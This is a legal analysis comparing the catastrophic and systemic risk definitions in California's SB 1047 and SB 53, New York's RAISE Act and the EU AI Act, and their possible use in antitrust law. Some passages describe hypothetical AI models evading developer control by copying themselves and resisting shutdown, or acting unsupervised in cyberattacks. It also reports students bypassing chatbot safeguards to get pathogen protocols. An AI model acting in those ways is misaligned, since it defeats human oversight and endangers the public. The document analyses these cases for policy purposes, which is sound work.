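# Catastrophic risk and safety protocols in frontier AI laws, and their possible use in antitrust law

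## The laws compared, and why antitrust raises the question of defining safety work

Frontier AI laws place duties on the companies that train the largest general-purpose AI models. The European Union, California and New York have each adopted one since 2024. All three respond to a worry that such a model might help someone build a biological weapon, carry out a cyberattack without human supervision, or escape its developer's control. Legislators therefore had to define which risks the laws cover and which precautions developers must write down.

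Those definitions may also come to matter in antitrust law, which Europeans call competition law. Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and several leading AI companies now say they want to work together on safety, so somebody has to decide what counts as safety work. No antitrust statute defines it, and the frontier AI laws come closer to doing so than any other existing law.

### Four laws and where they stand

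| Law | Adoption | Status in December 2026 | Authorities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 1047 (California) | Legislature passed it in August 2024; Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024 | Never became law | Attorney General, under the bill |
| SB 53 (California) | Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Office of Emergency Services; Attorney General |
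| RAISE Act (New York) | Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and a replacement text on 27 March 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | New office in the Department of Financial Services; Attorney General |
| EU AI Act, Chapter V | EU legislators adopted it in 2024 | Duties apply from 2 August 2025, enforcement powers from 2 August 2026 | European Commission, through its AI Office |

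SB 1047, by State Senator Scott Wiener, was the most demanding of the American texts. It would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost above $100 million. Before training one, a developer would have had to write a safety and security protocol and make it possible to shut the model down completely. The bill also barred the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", its term for mass casualties or very costly damage. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine such texts by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the bill would also have applied to computing providers and auditors. It also found that none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York has kept the shutdown requirement. Gluck (2024), in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*, reported that many in Silicon Valley,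 including OpenAI, resisted the bill. In his veto message, quoted by The Hill, Governor Newsom objected that a law aimed at the most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. The bill still matters because New York's legislators took up its vocabulary the following year.

After the veto, Newsom convened a working group, and SB 53, also by Wiener, followed the group's June 2025 report. A California State Assembly analysis calls the new bill "much narrower than its predecessor". SB 53 has two tiers. A frontier developer is one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. It must publish a short transparency report with each new model and report critical safety incidents to the state. A large frontier developer, with annual revenue above $500 million, must also publish and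 follow a frontier AI framework, which documents its protocols for managing catastrophic risk, the term that replaced critical harm. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025) explains that catastrophic risk assessments go to the California Office of Emergency Services. No official approves the framework or the model, and SB 53 does not restrict which models a developer may release if it publishes and follows its framework.

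New York ended up with nearly the same law as California, but only after replacing its first version. The RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 required a written safety and security protocol, as SB 1047 had. Governor Hochul signed it in December but complained in a memorandum of broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*). By then she had agreed changes with the legislature. The resulting second statute, known in New York as a chapter amendment, repealed the whole article and replaced it with a text modelled on California's. Counsel Stack's *New York § 1424* (2026) reproduces a section of the 2025 version with an effective date of 19 March 2026, so that version may have been in force for eight days before it was replaced.

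Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* compares the final Act with California's law point by point and shows that the frontier AI framework and the definition of catastrophic risk match. The differences are in enforcement. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California gives them 15 days. New York also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement every two years and share the cost of the new office. Its Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, while California's cap is $1 million for each violation. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) dates the opening of registration to 10 November, and a week later Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit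 to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

Chapter V of the EU AI Act covers general-purpose AI models. Every provider of such a model must keep technical documentation, give information to the businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Some models pose systemic risk, the EU's term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable models. Their providers must also assess and mitigate those risks, report serious incidents, secure the model against theft and evaluate it, including by attacking it as an adversary would. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and the Commission can also designate smaller models. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's November 2025 proposal to postpone parts of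 the Act, chiefly the rules for high-risk AI systems, would not change the two dates for Chapter V.

The American laws are unstable. Illinois has approved a similar law, SB 315, which takes effect in 2027. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they consider burdensome, and lawyers at Davis Wright Tremaine consider the California and New York statutes prime targets. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft US Senate bill that would override state AI laws altogether. Anyone who borrows a definition from a state law for another purpose therefore risks that law being struck down or overridden.

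### Why cooperation between rivals is legally risky

Each of these laws regulates developers individually, and none sets rules for cooperation between them. The RAISE Act comes closest, with a clause reproduced in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1424* (2026). Under that clause, the Act's duties add to other legal obligations and do not relieve anyone of them. Antitrust law therefore applies as before to a developer that works with a rival to meet its RAISE duties.

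The main US antitrust provision is Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Read literally, that would outlaw most business contracts, so courts condemn only unreasonable restraints. A plaintiff must prove that separate firms made an agreement and that it restrains trade unreasonably. Section 1 does not apply to a company that decides alone to hold back a model, because it has made no agreement with another firm.

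Courts use two main tests of reasonableness. Under the per se rule, they condemn agreements between competitors to fix prices, rig bids, divide up customers or limit output, without inquiring into the effects. Antitrust lawyers call these agreements naked restraints because they are not part of a legitimate joint project. Most other agreements fall under the rule of reason. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harms competition in some market. The defendants can then show that it also benefits competition, for example by making possible a product that neither firm could have made alone. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive arrangement would have brought the same benefits.

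Safety is hard to use as a defence in antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous structures. The Supreme Court rejected this defence, holding that a defendant cannot argue under the rule of reason that competition itself is unreasonable. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey of antitrust experts on cooperation between AI companies, one respondent read the case as arguably barring agencies and courts from weighing non-competition benefits against competitive harm. On that reading, AI companies could not defend an agreement by proving that slower development is safer. They would have to show that the agreement preserves or improves competition, perhaps because customers will pay for models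 they can trust.

The penalties explain why company lawyers are so cautious. Anyone injured in their business or property by a violation can sue and, if they win, collect three times their actual loss (treble damages) plus legal fees. Each defendant is liable for the whole sum and cannot make the others contribute. The Department of Justice can also prosecute naked restraints as crimes. Companies may ask the Department in advance for a business review letter, which states whether it intends to challenge a planned project. Several of the Chamber's respondents recommended this route for AI safety, though the letter does not bind private plaintiffs.

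In Europe the equivalent rule is Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. It prohibits agreements and looser "concerted practices" that have the object or effect of restricting competition, and its list of examples includes agreements to limit or control "technical development". In 2021 the European Commission applied it to an agreement between Volkswagen, BMW and Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum, although the case involved no price-fixing. It fined Volkswagen and BMW about €875 million, while Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the cartel. Article 101 exempts agreements that promote technical or economic progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, restrict no more than is indispensable and leave real competition in place. Unlike American courts, European courts do not treble damages, but the Commission can fine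 a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

### Four kinds of joint safety work

Joint safety work means any cooperation on AI safety between competing developers. There are roughly four kinds, and the antitrust risk tends to rise from one to the next, although the order can change depending on the details.

Sharing threat information is the form of cooperation that raises the least antitrust concern. For example, a company might warn others about a way of phrasing requests that gets past a model's safeguards against weapons questions, or about a group of accounts using its model for hacking. The companies exchange nothing about prices or plans, and each decides for itself how to respond. In the closest precedent, the US antitrust agencies stated in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber-threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Concerns arise when a warning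 also reveals commercial plans. A company that reports that its unreleased model can now find software vulnerabilities by itself is also telling its rivals what it will soon be selling.

That leakage is harder to avoid when companies test each other's models. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran safety evaluations on the other's publicly available models and published the results. Tests of released models reveal little that a paying customer could not learn. Before release, when testing could still prevent harm, the tester gets an early look at a rival's product and a fair idea of its launch date. Contracts can restrict the results to a separate team, and a court applying the rule of reason would consider whether the companies had taken such precautions.

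Common standards go further than exchanging information because developers commit to following them. Developers might agree on which dangerous capabilities to test for, what score should trigger extra safeguards, and which safeguards suffice. The state laws partly assume such agreement, since a frontier AI framework must describe how the developer incorporates "industry consensus best practices", and an industry cannot reach a consensus without some contact among its members. Courts usually judge standard-setting under the rule of reason. A standard can still keep competitors out. If every model must pass tests that cost millions of dollars, a start-up may give up, while the largest companies can easily afford them. One of the Chamber's respondents thought a standard-setting organisation could deal with safety within existing law, while another recalled a "long history" of industries setting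 anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

Coordinated delay, an agreement to postpone or limit the development or release of models, carries the greatest risk because it restrains what the companies compete on. On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California on behalf of other subscribers (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They allege that the companies agreed to slow down, largely on 12 September. That day, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to cooperate on slowing its progress, and the leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly responded in agreement. The plaintiffs object that the companies chose to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability",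 but they do not object to a company slowing down by itself.

A public essay and three public replies look like thin evidence of an agreement. Executives can endorse the same policy without promising one another anything, and federal courts dismiss complaints that show only parallel conduct. Still, talk of coordinated delay led to a lawsuit in six days. The companies read the law differently. Amodei's essay asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", whereas Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company saw no need to wait for an exemption before starting work. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies have also approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown.

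### The boundary a lawyer needs

Suppose a lawyer at one of these companies has to approve a regular call with a rival's safety team. The lawyer must write down what the engineers may discuss, and "safety" is too broad a description. The industry uses the word for testing whether a model can help someone make bioweapons, but also for protecting teenage users, making medical answers accurate and making coding assistants reliable. Some of those are matters of ordinary product quality, on which antitrust law expects rivals to compete.

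The lawyer could draft a definition from scratch and hope that a judge finds it sensible, or borrow one that a legislature has already adopted and limit the call to catastrophic risk as California and New York define it, or to systemic risk as the EU defines it. The borrowed definition would then be a legal anchor, meaning a definition in one law that marks what another law permits. Congress or an agency could do the same on a larger scale, and a bill in Congress would draw its own boundary for part of this work. Borrowing is practical because the large developers must already sort their work by these terms to comply with these laws, so their engineers and lawyers would not need to learn a second set of terms.

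Legislators wrote these terms to impose duties, which makes them difficult to reuse in antitrust law. A company that must report every catastrophic risk has reason to read the phrase narrowly, but if the same company were allowed to discuss catastrophic risk with its rivals, it would have reason to read the phrase as broadly as it can. A definition that is too loose could protect an agreement to hold back products or shut out a start-up. The harm from a narrow definition would be harder to notice, since companies might shift their joint work toward the risks the statute names and neglect those it omits, even if the omitted risks turn out to be more dangerous.

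## How California and New York define catastrophic risk

The American texts each describe a very large harm, require some link between that harm and a frontier AI model, and list the routes by which the harm must come about. They differ on how large the harm must be, how close the link must be and which routes count, so the exact wording matters to anyone who borrows one of these definitions.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) is the enrolled text of SB 1047, the final version that both houses passed and sent to Governor Newsom. Committee analyses from earlier that year describe drafts with different wording. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) is the RAISE Act as the legislature passed it in June 2025. The text of the two later laws appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of SB 53 in an online archive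 of AI laws, and in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the bill that replaced New York's first version. These two laws share a column because their definitions are almost identical.

| Element | SB 1047 | RAISE Act, June 2025 | SB 53 and final RAISE Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Term | Critical harm | Critical harm | Catastrophic risk |
| People killed or hurt | "Mass casualties", with no number | 100 or more deaths or serious injuries | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries |
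| Financial alternative | At least $500 million, except for weapons | At least $1 billion | More than $1 billion |
| Link to the harm | Model caused or materially enabled it | Developer's use, storage or release of the model caused or materially enabled it | Developer's work will materially contribute to it |
| Number of incidents | No limit | No limit | One |
| Routes | Weapons; cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; crimes by a model under limited oversight; other grave harms | Weapons; crimes by a model without meaningful human intervention | Expert-level help with weapons; cyberattacks and four types of crime by an unsupervised model; evading control |
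| Exclusions | Public information; immaterial contribution; harms unconnected to the developer | Some harms inflicted by other people | Public information; immaterial contribution; lawful federal activity; lost share value |

### Harm and the risk of harm

The older term, "critical harm," refers to an outcome. SB 1047 and the first version of the RAISE Act included bans on releasing a model when there was an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. American negligence law also uses the word "unreasonable," and courts applying it weigh the likelihood and severity of an injury against the burden of preventing it.

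In both states, a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work with a frontier model will contribute to one of the listed disasters, so the definition already takes likelihood into account. Neither state defines "foreseeable" or "material". In ordinary legal usage, a risk is foreseeable if a careful developer could anticipate it, and material if it is large enough to matter to a decision. Neither word implies that the risk is unacceptable. A developer may identify a catastrophic risk, explain how it manages that risk and still release the model.

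Because of this change, whether the term applies depends partly on a forecast, and the developer is usually the first to make it. A mass-casualty attack with an engineered virus was a critical harm under the older term however unlikely it seemed, but a developer that puts the chance close to zero can conclude that there is no catastrophic risk under the newer term.

### How large the harm must be

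SB 1047 never specified a number for "mass casualties". The first version of New York's RAISE Act set the threshold at 100 or more people, while SB 53 and the final RAISE Act set it at more than 50. Deaths and serious injuries count together. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 11 September 2025, gives the threshold in its synopsis as "more than 50 deaths", which is too narrow because an attack that killed one person and seriously injured 50 others would also meet the statutory number.

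Under every text, harm can qualify through its monetary value instead of casualties, except that SB 1047 required mass casualties when the harm involved weapons. The later laws doubled the monetary threshold from $500 million to $1 billion, and they also seem to have narrowed what counts towards it. SB 1047 referred simply to "damage", and the first RAISE Act to damages to "rights in money or property". SB 53 and the final RAISE Act require damage to property or loss of it, and define property as tangible or intangible. Destroyed data would probably qualify, and stolen trade secrets might too. Lost income is less likely to qualify. If a cyberattack shuts down a factory for a month without damaging it, a court might not treat the owner's lost sales as property.

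SB 53 and the final RAISE Act also require the whole harm to arise from a "single incident", a term neither law defines. A virus that spreads for months after one release is presumably one incident, because every infection arises from that release. A thousand thefts by different copies of a model, on different days and from different victims, look like a thousand incidents, even if the losses total several billion dollars. SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act had no such limit, and SB 1047 expressly included a "series of cyberattacks".

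### The link between the developer and the harm

A developer's work "materially contributes" to a harm if it is one of several causes and more than a trivial one. Someone who releases a virus is the main cause of the deaths that follow, but a model that helped design the virus can still have contributed materially. SB 53 and the final RAISE Act also require the harm to arise from an incident in which the model did one of the listed things. If a terrorist used a chatbot only to book a flight, the definition would not cover the developer's contribution to the attack.

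The first RAISE Act treated harm inflicted by another person differently. Under its clause on the "intervening human actor", such harm counted as the result of the developer's activities only if three conditions were met. The developer's activities had to be a substantial factor in the harm. The other person's conduct had to be reasonably foreseeable as a "probable consequence" of those activities. That conduct also had to be something that a different design, better security or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or reduced.

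The requirement of a probable consequence could have removed most of the weapons route. Every bioterrorist is an intervening human actor, and a developer with hundreds of millions of users could argue that a terrorist attack is never a probable consequence of releasing a model. The final Act omits this requirement but keeps a weaker provision from the first version, which leaves a large developer free to argue that some other person, entity or factor was responsible. A developer can use that argument in its defence, but it does not change which risks count as catastrophic. SB 53 has no equivalent provision.

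### The routes to harm

All four texts cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act referred to the creation or use of such a weapon. SB 53 and the final RAISE Act refer to a model providing "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing one.

Neither law defines "expert-level" assistance, but the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained the reasoning behind the phrase by comparing frontier models with search engines. A search engine might direct someone to information about deadly pathogens, whereas a frontier model can combine the information and guide the user through making a new one. The committee also cited a classroom exercise at MIT in which students got around the safeguards of several chatbots and had the names of four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour. The chatbots also produced detailed protocols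 for making the pathogens. The committee reported no attempt to follow those protocols in a laboratory, so the exercise is better evidence of what chatbots will write than of what a novice could do with it. "Expert-level" could describe either the quality of the answer or how much it raises the user's abilities. These can differ, because simple troubleshooting may help an amateur more than advanced advice helps a professional.

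A second route covers a model that acts without supervision. SB 1047 required only that human oversight be "limited". SB 53 and the final RAISE Act require "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", which is harder to satisfy. If someone starts an AI agent, glances at its log once a day and cannot follow what it is doing, the oversight is limited and arguably not meaningful. A person who approves each step clearly provides meaningful oversight. Cases between these are harder to classify, such as when a person chooses a target, leaves the agent to work for six hours and then reads a summary. The laws also do not specify whose oversight counts so, read literally, they exclude from this route an attack that a criminal closely supervises himself.

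The unsupervised conduct must be a cyberattack, which neither law defines, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. The two older texts covered any crime in the state's penal law that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence, as well as soliciting or aiding such a crime. The shorter list omits arson, for example, so it would not cover a model that used drones to burn down an empty refinery without being told to, though the model might have evaded someone's control in the process.

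Intent is also an unresolved problem. Murder and theft require a particular state of mind, and an early draft of SB 1047 addressed this by treating the model's conduct as if a human had engaged in it "with the requisite mental state", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). The enrolled bill and the later laws omit those words. A court might therefore have to decide whether the model's own intentions matter and, if so, how anyone could prove them.

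The remaining route in SB 53 and the final RAISE Act is "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", which requires neither a weapon nor a crime. A model would evade control if it copied itself to outside computers and kept running after its developer tried to stop it. Because the phrase includes the user, an agent that escaped its user's control might qualify even if the developer could still switch it off. Both cases still require a foreseeable and material risk of harm above the thresholds, so a small escape from a test environment is not enough by itself. SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act had no separate route for loss of control.

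SB 1047 had a catch-all for "other grave harms to public safety and security" of comparable severity, but the later texts dropped it. Companies can more easily predict what a closed list covers, but the list will miss dangers that nobody thought to include. For instance, a model that persuaded large numbers of people to injure themselves, while remaining under its developer's control, would not easily fit any of the current routes.

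### What the definitions leave out

The most important exclusion covers information that people could have found elsewhere. It is meant to isolate the danger that the model adds. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)*, an early version of the bill said a model had a "hazardous capability" only if the harm would be significantly more difficult to cause without such a model. The enrolled bill replaced this general comparison with an exclusion for information that an ordinary person could reasonably get from other public sources.

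SB 53 and the final RAISE Act exclude information that the public can already find "in a substantially similar form" without using a foundation model, their term for a general-purpose AI model of any size. The wording about form matters because much dangerous knowledge is public but scattered. The exclusion applies when a model recites a published paper, but it may not apply when a model combines forty papers into a working plan, since that plan may not exist anywhere else in a similar form. A developer also cannot rely on the exclusion by showing that a rival's chatbot gives the same answer, because a foundation model does not count as a public source. Under SB 1047, a model too small for the bill to cover would have counted as one.

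Another exclusion covers harm involving a model combined with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. This adds little because the main definition already requires a material contribution, but it may reassure developers whose models are used in other companies' products.

Both current laws also exclude "lawful activity of the federal government", such as a military cyber operation that uses a frontier model. The exclusion does not mention state or foreign governments. Because the activity must be lawful, it is arguable whether the exclusion covers operations whose legality is disputed. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body.

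A fall in the value of shares does not count as lost property. If a cyberattack destroys $600 million of equipment and the victim's shares then lose $5 billion in value, only the $600 million counts. Both states put this rule in a separate section from the definition of catastrophic risk, so a lawyer who copied only that definition into a contract would omit the rule, along with the definitions of property, frontier model and foundation model.

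### Which models and developers count

The same danger can fall inside or outside these definitions depending on who built the model and how. SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million. It also covered models made by fine-tuning one of these, meaning training it further on additional data, if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. The first RAISE Act kept the main thresholds but treated derived models differently. It included models made by distillation, in which a developer uses a larger model to train a smaller one with similar abilities, if the computing for the smaller model cost more than $5 million. Its duties applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train frontier models.

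SB 53 and the final RAISE Act kept the computing threshold but removed the cost tests for models. They also count the computing used for later fine-tuning and other material changes. The $500 million revenue test for large developers includes the revenue of affiliated companies. Neither law mentions distillation, so a small model distilled from a frontier model probably falls below the threshold, even if it is nearly as capable.

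California's legislators knew that the threshold might miss dangerous models. They acknowledged in SB 53's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that this may require another law. By January 2027 and annually after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. This review does not cover the definition of catastrophic risk.

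SB 53 defines catastrophic risk twice. The definition in the Business and Professions Code, which governs frameworks and reports to the state, refers to a frontier model. The definition in the Labor Code, which protects whistleblowers, refers to a foundation model, so it sets no computing threshold for the model, though the risk must still come from a frontier developer's activities. Suppose a frontier developer also sells a small model trained with 10²⁵ operations, and one of its safety engineers finds that the model can guide a novice through making a nerve agent. This could be a catastrophic risk under the Labor Code but not under the Business and Professions Code, so the engineer could have legal protection for reporting it even though the company's published framework does not have to address it.

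That protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* criticised the law for excluding thousands of other staff and for restricting what the remaining employees may report. The second criticism needs qualifying, because the law also protects covered employees who report violations of SB 53's transparency rules. New York's final Act has no whistleblower chapter and contains only the frontier-model version of the definition.

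### How California narrowed its definition in 2025

SB 53 began as a bill about whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), written for an April hearing, the bill first defined "critical risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work would result in more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. One possible cause of such harm was "a cyberattack", regardless of who directed it. The bill covered developers that had trained a model using computing power worth at least $100 million.

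By July the bill also required safety protocols and transparency reports, and its central term was catastrophic risk. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis dated 16 July, the term referred to harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct involving a dangerous capability". A separate definition listed the dangerous capabilities, including the capacity to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack", so the draft plainly covered a model that helped a human hacker. The computing threshold was now 10²⁶ operations, and the committee proposed adding a revenue threshold of $100 million.

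Amendments of 5 September merged the two parts, putting cyberattacks and crimes such as theft and extortion into one clause. The July draft had covered those crimes only if human intervention was limited, but had set no such condition for cyberattacks. The September text applied a stricter test of autonomy to both, and dropped the words about assisting and the phrase "scheme, or course of conduct". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the merger, the new exclusions and the increase in the revenue threshold to $500 million among changes that narrowed the bill in response to its opponents. But the definition also became wider in one respect, because the casualty threshold fell from more than 100 people to more than 50.

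The merger also removed a useful separate legal term for dangerous capabilities, which engineers can test for before anyone is hurt. The enacted definition instead describes what a model does during an incident.

The Senate accepted the Assembly's changes on 13 September by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Some descriptions of the bill did not reflect its amended text. The September analysis included a model that writes malicious code among its examples of the cyberattack route, although writing code for a human hacker no longer qualifies. A press release on Senator Wiener's California State Senate website gave "major cyber-attacks" as an example of incidents that developers must report, without mentioning autonomy.

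SB 53 gives some support for a broad reading of the final text, because it requires courts to construe the Act liberally to achieve its purposes. But the deletions are probably stronger evidence, and they favor a narrow reading. It is hard to argue that "single incident" includes a scheme when the legislature deleted the reference to a scheme. New York then adopted the September wording, so its definition has the same gaps.

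### One cyberattack under each text

An example shows the differences. Suppose a criminal gang uses a frontier model to attack electricity companies in California. The model finds a flaw in the companies' software, writes malicious code and gives exact instructions for using it. Gang members choose the targets, check the code and launch each stage themselves. The attack destroys equipment and data worth $2 billion in one night, and nobody is hurt. The developer and model meet every coverage threshold, and none of the model's help was available from public sources.

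The cyberattack on the electricity companies is a critical harm under SB 1047 because it caused more than $500 million in damage, electricity companies are critical infrastructure, and the model provided "precise instructions" for the attack. If the victims had been clothing retailers, the cyberattack provision would not have applied, and California would have had to rely on the bill's catch-all provision.

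The first RAISE Act probably would not have covered the attack. The loss is above $1 billion, but the Act had no separate provision for cyberattacks, and its provision on crimes required the model to act with "no meaningful human intervention". New York's Attorney General could have argued that the crimes provision included aiding and abetting, which suggests a model helping a human criminal, and that the model composed its answers without human help. That argument would be hard to sustain because gang members directed every stage.

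Under SB 53 and the final RAISE Act, a foreseeable and material risk of such an attack is not a catastrophic risk, because the gang supervised the attack. The attack does not count as evasion either. The Attorney General might argue that the gang had tricked the model into ignoring its developer's safeguards, but the definition requires the model to evade control, and here a person got around the safeguards while the model did what its user wanted. An agreement between developers that covered only catastrophic risk would also leave out this attack, despite the $2 billion loss.

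Now suppose that the attack does little damage to property but cuts the power to several hospitals, and 60 patients are seriously injured. It is unclear whether SB 1047 would apply, because it does not specify whether 60 injuries are mass casualties. The first RAISE Act would not apply, because 60 is below its threshold of 100. The two current laws, SB 53 and the final RAISE Act, have a low enough threshold, but they would not cover the attack because the gang supervised the model. If the model had planned and carried out the attack by itself, the 60 injuries would be enough under both.

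In a last variation, the gang carries out 40 separate attacks over a year, each causing $50 million in damage, for the same total of $2 billion. SB 1047 covers this because it includes a series of attacks. SB 53 and the final RAISE Act exclude it, both because the gang supervises the model and because the damage doesn't come from a single incident.

| Attack | SB 1047 | RAISE Act, June 2025 | SB 53 and final RAISE Act |
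| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gang directs it; $2 billion in one incident | Yes | Probably not | No |
| Gang directs it; 60 serious injuries | Unclear | No | No |
| Gang directs it; $2 billion over 40 incidents | Yes | Probably not | No |
| Model acts alone; $2 billion in one incident | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model acts alone; 60 serious injuries | Unclear | No | Yes |
| Model acts alone; $2 billion over 40 incidents | Yes | Probably | Probably not |

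The last row depends on how a court counts incidents. If a model used one software flaw to break into 40 companies within an hour, a court could reasonably treat that as a single incident with 40 victims. If the break-ins took place over a year and used different flaws, treating them as one incident would be much harder, even if the same model carried them all out.

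## How the EU AI Act defines systemic risk

The EU AI Act regulates systemic risk, whereas California and New York regulate catastrophic risk. Its definition refers to harm to broad public interests, such as health, security and fundamental rights, without describing a particular disaster or setting a minimum number of deaths. The Act applies the term both to models and to the dangers they pose, so a company must first determine whether its model is classed as one "with systemic risk" and then work out which dangers to manage.

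### Which models have systemic risk

*Article 51* of the EU AI Act, published online by the European Commission, classifies a model as having systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission can decide this on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel.

*Article 3* of the EU AI Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the recorded capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. This standard is relative, so a model that was among the world's best in 2024 may fall short of it by the end of 2026, even if the model is no less capable than before. The definition does not specify how many models count as the most advanced.

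Because capabilities are hard to measure, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a lower threshold than the American one. *Recital 111*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, describes computing power as one of several rough guides to capability and says the threshold should change over time. The count includes the main training run, fine-tuning, and the generation of artificial training data.

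The European Commission explained the procedure in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (July 2025). A provider should estimate the total computing power needed to train a model before the main training run and notify the Commission within two weeks if the estimate is above the threshold, so the notification may come before the model exists. The provider can argue at the same time that its model is an exception because it will not match the most advanced ones. The Commission puts the burden of proof on the provider and expects evidence such as benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training is unfinished.

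When the Commission classifies a model as posing systemic risk by its own decision, it must consider the criteria in Annex XIII. Some concern the model itself, including its number of parameters, training data, training compute, input types and evaluation results. The others concern its reach. The Annex presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU's internal market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it, and the Commission must also consider the number of registered end-users. The Annex does not rank these criteria, so the Commission could classify a popular model of moderate ability as posing systemic risk.

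### What makes a risk systemic

Article 3 defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and severity, and sets no minimum for either. A systemic risk must meet several further conditions.

A systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. If a model gives worse career advice to people with foreign names, its provider could argue that the risk fails this test because much weaker models have the same fault. Step-by-step help with engineering a virus more clearly meets the test while only the most advanced models can give it. Once weaker models can give it too, a provider could make the same argument, even though the danger to the public would be greater. The American exclusion for public information compares a frontier model with other public sources rather than with less advanced models.

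This condition fits awkwardly with Annex XIII. If the Commission classified a model because it had 10,000 business users, the provider would have to manage risks specific to capabilities the model might not have. The Commission adds to the difficulty by reasoning in its guidelines that a model without high-impact capabilities poses no systemic risk.

A systemic risk must also have a "significant impact on the Union market", meaning the EU's internal market. The definition covers epidemics, but it probably mentions the market because the EU adopted the Act largely under its power to regulate that market. The Act does not define "significant". A deadly epidemic would disrupt the market enough to qualify on any reading, but a serious violation of a small minority's rights might not.

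That impact must come from the models' reach or from harm to one of five public interests: health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The harm can be one that has already happened or one that a provider could reasonably foresee. Because the Act joins reach and harm with "or", reach alone seems to be enough. For example, if thousands of European businesses used one model to prepare their accounts, an error it repeated everywhere could disturb the market without affecting anyone's health or rights.

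The last condition is that the risk can spread "at scale across the value chain", which includes the developer, the businesses that build on its model, and their customers. A hidden security flaw fits this condition well, because every product that uses the model has the flaw too. A terrorist's use of the developer's own chatbot fits less well, since no other business is involved. The Commission could answer that the dangerous capability also spreads to other products, where other terrorists could use it.

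### How the Code of Practice turns the definition into a list

Providers can sign a voluntary Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the Act. The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting. The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out how a provider should identify systemic risks. The provider then manages those risks under a written Safety and Security Framework.

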